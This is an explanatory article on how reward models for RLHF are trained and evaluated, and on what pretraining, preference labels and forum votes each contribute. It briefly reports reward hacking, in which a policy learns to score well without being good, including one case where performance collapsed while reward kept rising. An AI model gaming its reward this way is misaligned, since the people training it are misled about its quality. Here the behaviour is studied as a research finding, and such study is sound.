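# What preference data, active selection and pretraining each contribute to reward models

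## How a reward model is trained and its quality measured

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. Developers use reward models because nobody can write a formula for a helpful or tactful answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a raw language model into an assistant, people compare a limited number of responses, and developers fit a reward model to these comparisons. The reward model then scores the far more numerous responses that the assistant produces during training.

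Developers first pretrain a network on a large body of unlabelled text, then fit it to comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better response. Because labels cost money, developers may also use a rule to choose which comparisons to pay for. To work out what pretraining, comparisons and selection each contribute, one needs to know the training steps and have an agreed measure of a good reward model, which is the harder part.

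### From unlabelled text to a score

Training starts with self-supervised pretraining, in which a network reads unlabelled text and predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. Developers often follow this with supervised fine-tuning, which continues the same prediction task on prompts paired with good answers. The model that a reward model is built from is called its base model, and it may or may not have been fine-tuned in this way.

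A language model's final layer converts its internal state into a probability for every possible next token. The tutorial *Reward Modeling* (2025) describes replacing that layer with a single linear layer that maps the internal state at the last token of the response to one number, the response's score. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the new layer has about 4,000 weights, and the other weights come from the earlier training. The new weights usually start at random, so the scores are meaningless before training on the first label, no matter how much text the model was trained on.

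The next step is to collect comparisons between responses. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this kind of data works so well because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Labellers often mark how strongly they prefer a response, but developers usually train only on which response was preferred. That response may still be incorrect, since it only has to be better than the other one. The preference can come from a person (a human label) or from another model (an AI label). Many teams new to the method use AI labels because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human labels at about $500,000.

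### The Bradley-Terry model

To fit scores to verdicts, developers need an assumption about how the one produces the other. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

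The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference in score. Training adjusts the weights to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, on average over all comparisons, the loss

loss = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

Suppose the network gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the probability of A is 0.69. The loss is 0.37 if the labeller chose A and 1.17 if the labeller chose B. The label pushes on the gap between the scores with a strength equal to the probability the network gave the option the labeller rejected. That strength is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 0.69 if the labeller chose B, so the less expected label pushes a little more than twice as hard. Once training has widened the gap to 2, the probability of A is 0.88, and another label for A pushes with a strength of only 0.12.

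Only the differences between a reward model's scores matter. The teaching page *Reward Model Training Demo* notes that adding the same constant to every response's score changes no preference probability, so a score of 1.2 is neither good nor bad on its own.

### Training a policy against the score

With the reward model in hand, developers train the policy, which is the language model that will actually answer users. The policy writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a policy gradient algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes responses with above-average scores more likely. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the quantity to maximise as

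average score − λ × KL(policy, starting policy)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from where it began, and λ sets the price of moving. The penalty helps to preserve what the model learned earlier.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It scores a response by how probable the policy makes it relative to the model the policy started from.

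Pretraining sets the reward model's starting weights, and developers compute the training loss from the comparisons. Active selection determines which pairs that loss includes, for example by picking those on which the model is least certain.

### Measures of quality

The easiest measure to compute is accuracy on held-out labels: the share of unseen comparisons in which the reward model gives the labeller's choice the higher score. Random guessing scores 50%, and because people disagree with each other, the highest achievable accuracy on human labels is in practice well below 100%. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 16,038 human-labelled pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models. With ties excluded, the most accurate reward model they tested agreed with 66.6% of the votes.

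Benchmarks apply the same idea to a fixed public set of prompts. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six domains, including factuality, mathematics and safety. Most items have one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25% of these right. The best model in the paper's table averaged 84.1%. This figure can't be compared with the 66.6% above, because the labels in RewardBench 2 come mostly from programs, AI judges and manual checks of correctness, and a correct response may not be the one that visitors to a website would vote for.

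A third measure, best-of-N sampling, requires no further training. A policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and the researcher checks how good that response is. As N grows, the batch is more likely to contain a good response, but also more likely to contain a bad one that scores well. Frick and colleagues therefore plot how the quality of the chosen response changes as N rises to 32. On a coding benchmark, many reward models chose worse responses as N grew.

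Developers ultimately care about the trained policy. Measuring its quality means running the reinforcement learning and judging the results. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that this is expensive and noisy, and depends on the algorithm, the compute and many smaller settings. The paper also notes that if human approval both trains the reward model and judges the policy, a flaw in that approval goes undetected at both stages.

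### Where accuracy and policy quality part

A reward model's accuracy only partly predicts the quality of the policy trained with it, so the policy's quality still has to be measured directly. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results for 113 reward models. When they ran PPO with 17 reward models, the relationship mostly disappeared. Very weak reward models produced weak policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced worse policies because their base model came from a different lineage than the policy.

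Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a milder version of the same gap. They trained ten reward models on copies of one dataset, each with a different share of its labels flipped, and used each model in turn as the ground truth for judging the other nine. Accuracy had a rank correlation with policy quality of 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy still produced policies of quite different quality.

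Part of the explanation is that best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while policy gradient also uses the distances between them. A reward model could rank every response correctly on a scale from −1 to 1 but give nearly all the likely ones scores between 0.49 and 0.51. Its accuracy would be perfect, but training would be slow, because policy gradient weights each response by how far its score is from the average, and here that distance is about 0.01. Razin and colleagues prove that the time to reach a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses.

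They also tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using labels from another reward model in place of human judgement. A perfectly accurate reward model with artificially compressed scores improved the policy more slowly than several reward models that were 59% to 66% accurate on the policy's own responses. The less accurate models have this advantage only in the early epochs. Under long training, their low accuracy causes the true reward to level off sooner, and it can fall. This is reward hacking, in which optimisation drives the policy towards responses that score well but are not good.

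Measured accuracy also depends on which models wrote the test responses. One of their reward models, trained only on responses from other models, reached 76% accuracy on such responses and 59% on the policy's own. Another, trained only on the policy's responses, reached 63% and 66% respectively. The first looks better on a conventional test set but was worse for training the policy. Optimisation increases the mismatch because it changes the distribution of responses the reward model has to score. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) concludes from this shift that held-out accuracy cannot by itself guarantee a good policy.

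*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a wrong score for a response the policy almost never writes has next to no effect. A wrongly low score for a mediocre response can help, because a policy that writes mediocre responses often and excellent ones rarely may otherwise settle on the mediocre ones for a long time. Accuracy counts all these errors equally. Across 13 reward models and four small policies, its rank correlation with policy improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. A version of accuracy that does not penalize the harmless errors usually correlated better, but also stayed below 0.4.

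All of these reinforcement learning experiments judged policies with a reward model or automatic benchmarks, whereas Frick and colleagues used human votes. They had nine reward models pick winning and losing responses for 8,000 prompts, trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each resulting set with DPO, and collected 12,190 votes on Chatbot Arena. The original model was rated 1178 and the best of the nine copies 1216. Four copies were rated between 1172 and 1176, no better than the original, including the one trained with the largest reward model in the test, which had 340 billion parameters. Scores on the original RewardBench, an older benchmark than RewardBench 2, correlated negatively with these ratings. Accuracy on the human-labelled pairs was the best predictor they found. This supports using accuracy when the labels come from the same kind of voter who will judge the policy, but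 the evidence covers only nine reward models and one starting policy, and DPO, unlike PPO, never lets the policy drift away from a fixed set of responses.

Training with a reward model can also make a policy much worse, not just fail to improve it. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied generative reward models, which write out their reasons before giving a verdict instead of outputting only a score. Two of them scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. The policy kept improving when trained with the first, but when trained with the second, its performance collapsed while its reward kept rising. On one of the benchmarks, an AI judge found unsound reasons behind 59% of the second model's correct verdicts, compared with 40% of the first's. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) tested reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Training with the smallest tended to raise the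 reward by making answers longer. The largest produced the best policies, but a higher RewardBench score did not reliably lead to a better policy.

Higher accuracy is therefore decent evidence that a reward model is better for best-of-N, but weaker evidence that a policy trained with it will be better. A claim about the value of pretraining or labels needs to state which measure it is based on.

### Crediting each source

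The marginal contribution of a data source is the change in quality when a researcher varies that source and holds the others fixed. This change depends on the settings at which the others are held. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Accuracy on held-out comparisons (invented) | 500 labels | 50,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 52% | 60% |
| Pretrained network | 68% | 72% |

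Accuracy rises by 20 points from the top left of the table, with neither pretraining nor the extra labels, to the bottom right, with both. If pretraining is added first, it raises accuracy by 16 points and the extra labels add 4. If the labels are added first, they add 8 points and pretraining adds 12. The labels' share of the gain in the same four experiments is therefore a fifth or two fifths, depending on the order. Averaging the two orders, as the Shapley value in game theory does, attributes 14 points to pretraining and 6 to the labels. But a developer who already has a pretrained network works only in the bottom row, where the extra labels add 4 points.

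The measured contributions of pretraining and labels depend as much on the starting point as on the order in which they are added. With no labels, both networks would score about 50%, since the new output layer is random. Adding pretraining at that point doesn't improve the score, and the labels that follow account for the full 22-point rise to 72%, most of it from the first 500. Early labels can therefore be indispensable to a reward model even when later ones add little.

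The contribution of active selection can only be measured for a given number of labels. It is the difference in quality between a reward model trained on examples that a rule chose for labeling and one trained on the same number of examples drawn at random from the same pool. This difference shrinks to zero when there are enough labels to cover the whole pool.

Experiments rarely fill in such a table cleanly, but Malik and colleagues came close when they trained reward models on several base models with two published sets of comparisons, both made up largely of AI labels. Combining the sets worked better than using either one alone on every base model. In mathematics the base model mattered far more than the comparisons, and reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model outscored some built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Pretraining doesn't explain all of the difference between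 base models. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share the same pretrained network and differ only in what their developers did afterwards, yet the reward models built on them performed differently.

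## What the pretrained model already knows about quality

Although a new reward model's scores start out random, most of its weights come from the base model and may already encode a lot about what makes a response good. Pretraining could supply useful features, such as whether an answer is on topic, and a few labels would then be enough to connect them to the score. It could also supply values that nobody chose, such as a tendency to score words about freedom above words about love, and removing these would take more labels. The choice of base model could therefore affect how many labels are needed.

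### Reading quality off a fixed network

Researchers test for useful features with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a network's internal activations while the network itself stays fixed. They run a prompt and a response through the network and record the activations at one layer. In a small model such as Llama 3.2 1B, these form a list of 2,048 numbers. If h is that list, the probe computes

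p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ is the logistic function, w holds one weight per activation and b is a constant. Training adjusts only w and b, so that p moves towards 1 for responses that labellers preferred and towards 0 for responses they rejected. For a new pair, the probe's prediction is whichever response has the higher p. Because b is the same for both responses, the prediction depends only on the sign of w · (h(A) − h(B)).

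A probe is in effect a reward model with every layer frozen except the last. It can only weight activations the network already produces, so if it predicts preferences on unseen pairs, those activations must have carried information about quality before any preference training. Training a full reward model also changes the activations, so its accuracy reflects both what the network started with and what the labels added. The probe has to be tested on unseen pairs because 500 labelled pairs contain only 1,000 responses, each represented by 2,048 numbers, and a linear classifier can almost always separate that few points perfectly, even if the labels are random.

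*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) probed models from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families before and after preference training, using three sets of comparisons. In HH-RLHF, people compared a chatbot's responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 labelled the comparisons in UltraFeedback and Nectar. The table shows accuracy on unseen pairs, first for the purely pretrained model and then for the preference-trained version.

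| Comparisons | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (human labels) | 58.2%, then 57.7% | 61.5%, then 61.0% | 57.7%, then 59.4% |
| UltraFeedback (AI labels) | 62.6%, then 62.8% | 60.2%, then 62.3% | 62.1%, then 60.0% |
| Nectar (AI labels) | 77.7%, then 79.4% | 79.0%, then 80.4% | 75.3%, then 76.3% |

Every probe of a pretrained model beat the 50% expected from guessing. Preference training changed accuracy by at most 2.1 points, which is within the margins of error. The choice of comparisons affected accuracy far more. On HH-RLHF, the accuracies were close to the 63% rate at which two annotators agree, though that rate is not necessarily a ceiling on accuracy. Accuracy peaked in the middle-to-late layers, at around layer 15 of 28 in the Qwen model.

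The paper also reports that the average activations of preferred and rejected responses lie 2.6 to 3.8 standard deviations apart, but the accuracies on unseen pairs are better evidence of what the pretrained model knows about quality. If one direction in the network separated the two groups that well, a threshold along it would sort at least about 90% of responses correctly, and no probe came close to that. The distance can be large anyway because small chance differences add up over thousands of activations. With 2,048 independent activations and 500 responses in each group, random labels alone would put the averages about 2.9 standard deviations apart.

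The models might also have seen the labels during pretraining, since all three datasets are public. To check this, Galatolo and Beloucif probed Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, on Nectar, released that November. Accuracy was 78.3%, similar to that of the newer models, so memorised labels can't explain the Nectar result.

It is less clear what the probes detect. Their errors were concentrated among pairs of similar length on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, but tended to be pairs whose responses differed in length on Nectar. We would expect both patterns if the probes relied partly on length, which might be detectable even in the activations of a network with random weights. The paper reports no probe of an untrained network, so its accuracies show that pretrained activations contain information about preferences, but not how much of that information came from pretraining.

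Finding the right weights still requires labels. Galatolo and Beloucif also prompted instruction-tuned models to judge the pairs directly, without any labels to learn from. Qwen 3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B scored within two points of chance on all three datasets. Qwen 3 14B agreed with 89.9% of the AI labels in Nectar and 71.2% of those in UltraFeedback, but only 47.2% of the human labels in HH-RLHF. A model that agrees closely with an AI labeller may therefore fail to predict what people chose.

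With 500 labels, training more of the network did not reliably beat the probe. The comparison used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of weights added inside the network. On Qwen 3 0.6B, a LoRA classifier reached 85.5% on Nectar, ten points above the probe, but 57.2% on UltraFeedback, five points below it. On HH-RLHF, the two scored about the same.

### Spreading 500 labels over 50,000 pairs

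If a probe can learn preferences from 500 labels, it can label many more pairs cheaply. Galatolo and Beloucif trained a probe on 500 labelled pairs, used it to label up to 50,000 others, and trained policies on the resulting data with DPO or one of three related methods. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model then compared the policies' responses to 500 prompts, so the results measure policy quality as judged by an AI model, not reward model accuracy.

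They first compared this with DPO trained directly on the same 500 human labels from HH-RLHF. The policy trained on probe labels won more often for four of the five models. Its largest lead was with Qwen 3 14B, where it won 47.0% of comparisons and lost 28.6%. With Gemma 3 4B, its win and loss rates were nearly equal, at 38.0% and 37.6%. The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, did slightly worse with probe labels.

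Next they gave the direct method more human labels while keeping the probe at 500. With 1,000 labels, the direct method overtook the probe for Gemma 3 4B but still trailed for the other four models. With 2,500, it was ahead for all five. For most models, the direct method therefore needed between 1,000 and 2,500 labels to match the probe with 500. The probe reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five, well short of the hundredfold reduction in the paper's conclusion. When the direct method had all 50,000 human labels, the probe-trained policies lost between 61% and 67% of comparisons.

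The claim that probe labels can rival the full set rests mainly on results with IPO, a variant of DPO designed to overfit less. With IPO, policies trained on probe labels beat those trained on 50,000 human labels for three of the five models on HH-RLHF. But policies trained on random labels beat those trained on probe labels in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Something other than label quality is therefore deciding the result, so wins over human labels under IPO are poor evidence that the probe's labels are good. With DPO on HH-RLHF, probe labels beat random ones for four of the five models, but only by 3 to 7 points.

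Four people also judged 250 pairs of responses, or about 40 for each comparison between two policies. Like the AI judge, they preferred DPO policies trained on the full set of human labels. The human and AI judgements differed for IPO on Llama 3.2 3B, although the paper describes them as agreeing throughout. The people preferred the probe-trained policy to both alternatives, whereas the AI judge preferred either alternative. With so few human judgements, it is hard to tell which result is right.

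### The same comparisons on different base models

If pretraining supplies useful features, then a better base model should produce a more accurate reward model from the same labels. In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) trained reward models from three pretrained networks on two sets of human labels. The first, rm-static, has 76,300 pairs of machine-written responses that people compared. The second, SHP, has responses that people wrote on Reddit, with labels taken from users' votes. Training updated all the weights. The table gives average accuracy on unseen pairs over three to five runs.

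| Base model | rm-static | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 60.5% | 60.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.8% | 64.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.4% | 66.5% |

Moving from the weakest base model to the strongest added 7.9 points on rm-static and 5.7 on SHP. The paper's proposed training method added between 0.8 and 1.3 points on any one base model. However, the largest network has more than 40 times as many parameters as the smallest, and its pretraining text was different and far larger. A larger network might also make better use of the labels. A cleaner test of pretraining would compare networks of the same size that differ only in their pretraining text.

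The proposed method offers a possible reason why a few hundred labels go so far. In a linear probe with d activations and n comparisons, the unavoidable error in the scores shrinks in proportion to d/n. Yao and colleagues prove that if only k of the activations matter, the best achievable error shrinks in proportion to

k log(d/k) / n

even if nobody knows in advance which k they are. Searching every possible subset would take far too long, so in practice they add a penalty on the size of the weights that drives most of them to zero.

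On a frozen Llama-3.2-1B, the penalised probe was at least 3% more accurate than an ordinary one on rm-static. With 800 labels, it used about 92 of the 2,048 activations (4.5%). Putting k = 92 into the formula gives about 285 in place of 2,048, so by this rough measure the probe would need about a seventh as many labels. The penalty forces most weights to zero whether or not the activations it drops matter, and the share used rose to 7.5% with 3,200 labels. Still, the gain in accuracy suggests that much of the useful information is in a small share of the activations.

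The Tulu and Llama reward models showed that the benefit of a good base model comes only partly from pretraining. To measure the rest, Malik and colleagues also trained reward models from networks that had only been pretrained, using the same comparisons, most of them labeled by AI. The reward model built on pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9 on RewardBench 2, compared with 72.8 for the one built on the instruction-tuned version. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the scores were 68.2 and 73.3. In mathematics, the pretrained Qwen model scored 68.3 and the pretrained Llama model 61.2, so most of Qwen's advantage in that domain was present before instruction tuning.

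Later training raised RewardBench 2 scores by 5 to 8 points but hardly changed the probes' accuracy. This may be because the probes were tested on unseen pairs from the same dataset they were trained on, whereas RewardBench 2 tests reward models on new kinds of prompts. Later training may help a reward model apply what it learns to new tasks without making pairs like those it was trained on much easier to separate.

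Later training may also remove information about less common preferences. Galatolo and Beloucif tested this on PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries, by grouping its conversations by participants' location and age. In pretrained models, the average activations of preferred and rejected responses were clearly separated, much as they were on standard datasets. In the publicly released versions of these models, after instruction tuning and preference training, the averages were much closer together or no longer distinct. On standard datasets, the same training had moved them up to 40% further apart.

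Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that alignment erases preferences that differ from those the model was aligned to, and that aligned models are therefore poor judges for people who hold the erased preferences. Their plots of the averages don't establish erasure, because two averages can move closer together while a probe still separates the responses just as well. The paper gives no probe accuracy for aligned models on PRISM.

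They also trained policies for one group in PRISM, people aged 18 to 24 in Africa. They trained a probe on 500 of the group's labels and used it to label about 27,000 pairs from the whole dataset. In six of eight settings, a policy trained on the probe's labels produced responses closer to those the group had preferred than a policy trained directly on all the group's own labels did. Closeness here means similarity between numerical representations of the texts, which may reflect style more than quality, and nobody from the group judged the responses.

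### Values inherited from the base model

Accuracy on comparisons reveals little about values that few comparisons involve. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for such values in ten open reward models that ranked among the top 40 on RewardBench. Four were built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3. The researchers recorded how each reward model ranked a list of one-word answers to 54 short questions. Half the questions asked about the best thing, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and half asked about the worst. The answers came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure concern with agency (individual goals, with words such as "freedom" and "success") and communion (relationships, with words such as "love" and "family").

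When the question was about the greatest thing, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing, which would not happen if the models simply gave certain words high scores regardless of the question. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The ten highest-scoring words for the Llama-based models still included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words in their top ten.

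A second dictionary, which covers moral concerns, gave less clear results. Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher on the positive questions, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the negative questions. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may have more to do with the words themselves than with values.

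Public reward models differ in size and in other ways besides their base models. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, and none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same pattern in the language models they were built on. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the questions. The pattern appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions, so it existed before any preference training.

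They also derived a reward from the difference between two language models. When developers train a policy with a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times an exponential function of its reward. One can therefore treat any language model as the result of training another this way and solve for the implied reward. Up to a scale and a constant for each prompt, that reward is log(q/p), where p is the probability of a response under the starting model and q is its probability under the other.

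On its own, this ratio gives too much importance to words that neither model would ever use. If a word's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion, its log ratio is 6.9. A word whose probability doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 gets only 0.69, although that change is the one a user would notice. Christian and colleagues therefore weight the ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

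score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

The rare word's score is now close to zero, and the common word's is 0.26. To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the score identified all ten.

They then used the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B as the starting model and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B as the other model. For the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" scored highest among more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

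### How far more comparisons remove them

The clearest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and kept the comparisons and training settings identical, so any difference had to come from the base models. They trained on two collections that mix human and AI labels. With the 77,000 comparisons in the Skywork collection, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 training steps. The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained.

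The researchers repeated the training with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from the other collection, Unified Feedback. More comparisons reduced the gap, and they estimate that mitigating it takes about 100,000 or more. A reward model built on a third base model, Qwen2.5-3B, favoured communion more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and its gap from the Llama-based one persisted even with 106,000 comparisons.

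Two public reward models had a large gap after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers used a method that preserves the base model's ability to generate text. The method may also preserve the base model's values, which could explain the gap, but nobody has tested this.

The values probably last partly because ordinary comparisons seldom bear on whether love is better than freedom. Training can make a reward model better at judging code or factual answers while barely changing its scores on such questions. This would also explain why 500 labels can be enough to find useful features when 77,000 are too few to remove an inherited value. The labels in a probe experiment directly concern what the probe has to predict, whereas few labels in a general preference dataset concern agency or communion.

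The experiments show that the comparisons didn't determine the ranking, but they don't show which ranking is better. They also measure scores for one-word answers, not the behaviour of policies trained on those scores. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in longer responses. The size of the effect in a finished assistant is unknown.

### Higher scores for the base model's own responses

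A base model also affects whose writing a reward model scores highly. Malik and colleagues collected responses to 977 prompts from eight language models and ranked them with reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen. They compared how different reward models ranked the same responses, since a Qwen-based reward model might rank Qwen's responses highly just because they are good. Reward models built on each base model ranked responses from that model, or from closely related ones, higher than the other reward models did. The effect was slight but statistically significant.

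The pattern held among reward models trained on the same comparisons, but the comparisons also had an effect. Reward models trained on the Tulu comparisons, some of which contain responses written by a Tulu model, ranked Tulu's responses higher than reward models trained on the Skywork comparisons did. A test set whose responses all came from one model could therefore favour reward models built on that model, which is one reason Malik and colleagues used responses from 20 models in RewardBench 2.

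## Extra training on unlabelled responses and forum votes

Ordinary pretraining teaches a network to continue text, but not to compare two responses to the same prompt. Some developers therefore add a training stage after pretraining, before they fit the model to human comparisons. This stage uses far more data than they could afford to label. They hope the reward model will then need fewer human comparisons, or learn more from the ones it has.

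This stage can train on votes from public websites, where people have already shown which answers they like, or on responses that nobody has judged. If forum votes improve a reward model, part of the improvement comes from human preferences that someone else collected for another purpose. Measuring what unlabelled responses contribute therefore requires responses that nobody has judged.

### Pairs made from public websites

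Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried the idea in 2021 under the name preference model pretraining ("preference model" is another name for a reward model). Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, made pairs from three websites:

- On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, they scored each answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, and added 1 if the person who asked had accepted it. They then paired two answers to the same question with different scores. Answers with 3 and 4 upvotes both score 2, so near-ties like this drop out. This gave 5.8 million training pairs.
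- On Reddit, they paired comment threads that were identical except for the last comment, and counted the one with more upvotes as better. This gave 1.1 million pairs.
- On Wikipedia, they took edits that reverted suspected vandalism and counted the restored text as better. This gave 1.4 million pairs.

They then split each pair into two simpler ones. If A had beaten B, the network learned to score A higher with the word "good" in front of it than with "bad", and to score B higher with "bad" than with "good". It therefore learned to tell good text from bad without learning a detailed ranking. After fine-tuning on 500 comparisons, this version was on average 5% more accurate than one trained on the original pairs, and 2% more accurate after 5,000. The researchers suggest that learning a detailed ranking from one website makes it harder to learn a different ranking from the next dataset. In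 a test with made-up symbols, pretraining on a very different ranking gave worse results than no such pretraining.

To measure the gain from the whole stage, they fine-tuned models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on seven datasets. With 500 comparisons, the extra stage clearly raised average accuracy for models above about 1 billion parameters, but smaller models didn't seem to benefit. With 5,000 comparisons, these larger models still gained, but less. Only one of the seven datasets, in which people compared summaries, resembles the data developers normally use to train reward models. The others test common sense and ethical judgement.

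Another experiment helps to separate the votes from the extra reading. The training loss had two parts:

loss = comparison loss + next-token loss on the better text

The extra training stage consistently helped when it combined the next-token loss with the comparison loss. With only the comparison loss, it helped when fine-tuning data was scarce but eventually did worse than no extra stage. With only the next-token loss, it made almost no difference, even though the network was trained on text that voters had liked, so the gain depended on the comparisons. Askell and colleagues suspect that the comparison loss alone teaches shortcuts, such as judging by length, and that predicting text makes the network keep more useful features.

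In a further test on Reddit data, the researchers replaced the worse comment in each pair with text from a language model. The model trained on these pairs did much better on the common-sense dataset, and somewhat better on summaries, than the one trained on pairs of human comments. Both datasets contain text written by models, which may explain the advantage. Neither version was consistently better on the ethics datasets.

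### Fifteen million forum votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used forum votes on a much larger scale, training Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers. They used the Bradley-Terry loss and counted the answer with more net votes as better.

They chose Stack Exchange after comparing three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, each trained on 800,000 pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit or Quora. The Stack Exchange version did best on all five sets of tests. It agreed with 62.8% of the Chatbot Arena votes that Frick and colleagues had collected, although this training included no comparisons of chatbot responses. A version trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board reached 62.9%, so votes on mathematics answers seem to reflect qualities that people also like in answers to other questions.

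The researchers then tracked the loss on 12 test sets as the number of training pairs grew, and found three patterns:

- On adversarial tests, where the worse response looks good but is off topic or contains an error, the loss fell steadily for models of every size.
- On objective tests, where a response is right or wrong, the benefit depended on size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of the six. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six.
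- On subjective tests, which measure agreement with the preferences of people or an AI judge, more votes did not help at any size. The loss soon levelled off or even rose.

Surprisingly, training on human votes did not improve the prediction of human preferences, and the proposed explanation is style. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of forum pairs in which the longer answer had won and 57% of those in which the shorter one had won. The first figure then stayed about the same while the second rose, so the model came to rely less on length. Chatbot Arena voters and GPT-4 often favour long, heavily formatted responses, so a model that ignores length will agree with them less.

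When the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the largest model pulled ahead of the 7-billion-parameter one on the human-labelled tests, but more training pairs still did not help. The adjustment made little difference on HelpSteer2, whose labels come from trained annotators, and the trend was flat there too. Length and formatting therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the researchers leave the question open.

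The choice of judge also affected how many votes seemed useful. The researchers used the reward models to pick the best of 256 responses and had AI judges rate the chosen responses. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, the largest reward model did best after 600,000 training pairs. On Arena-Hard, whose instructions to the judge ask for concise answers, results kept improving until about 10 million pairs.

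### What the votes add to ordinary comparisons

Forum votes may still help predict preferences despite the flat trend on subjective tests, because developers would normally fine-tune the model on purpose-collected comparisons afterwards. Wang, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned both the ordinary Qwen model and the one trained on forum votes, using three collections of comparisons. They describe all three as human preferences, although GPT-4 labelled one of them, UltraFeedback. The table gives the gain in accuracy from training on forum votes first, in percentage points, for the 7-billion-parameter model and then the 72-billion-parameter one. The last two columns are averages over eight objective tests and three adversarial ones, respectively.

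| Comparisons used for fine-tuning | Chatbot Arena votes | Objective tests | Adversarial tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 (human labels) | 1.6, then 1.9 | 2.6, then 5.2 | 4.8, then 3.4 |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 (AI labels) | 0.6, then 1.8 | 2.1, then 3.3 | 1.4, then −0.5 |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 (human labels, according to the paper) | 0.6, then 0.8 | 1.6, then 0.8 | 1.3, then −0.4 |

The gain was generally largest with the smallest collection and had mostly disappeared at 800,000 comparisons. This fits the 2021 results, although the three collections also differ in their prompts and labellers. The paper's own percentages look larger because they are relative to the starting accuracy. For example, its 14% gain on a coding test is a rise from 60.8% to 69.3%.

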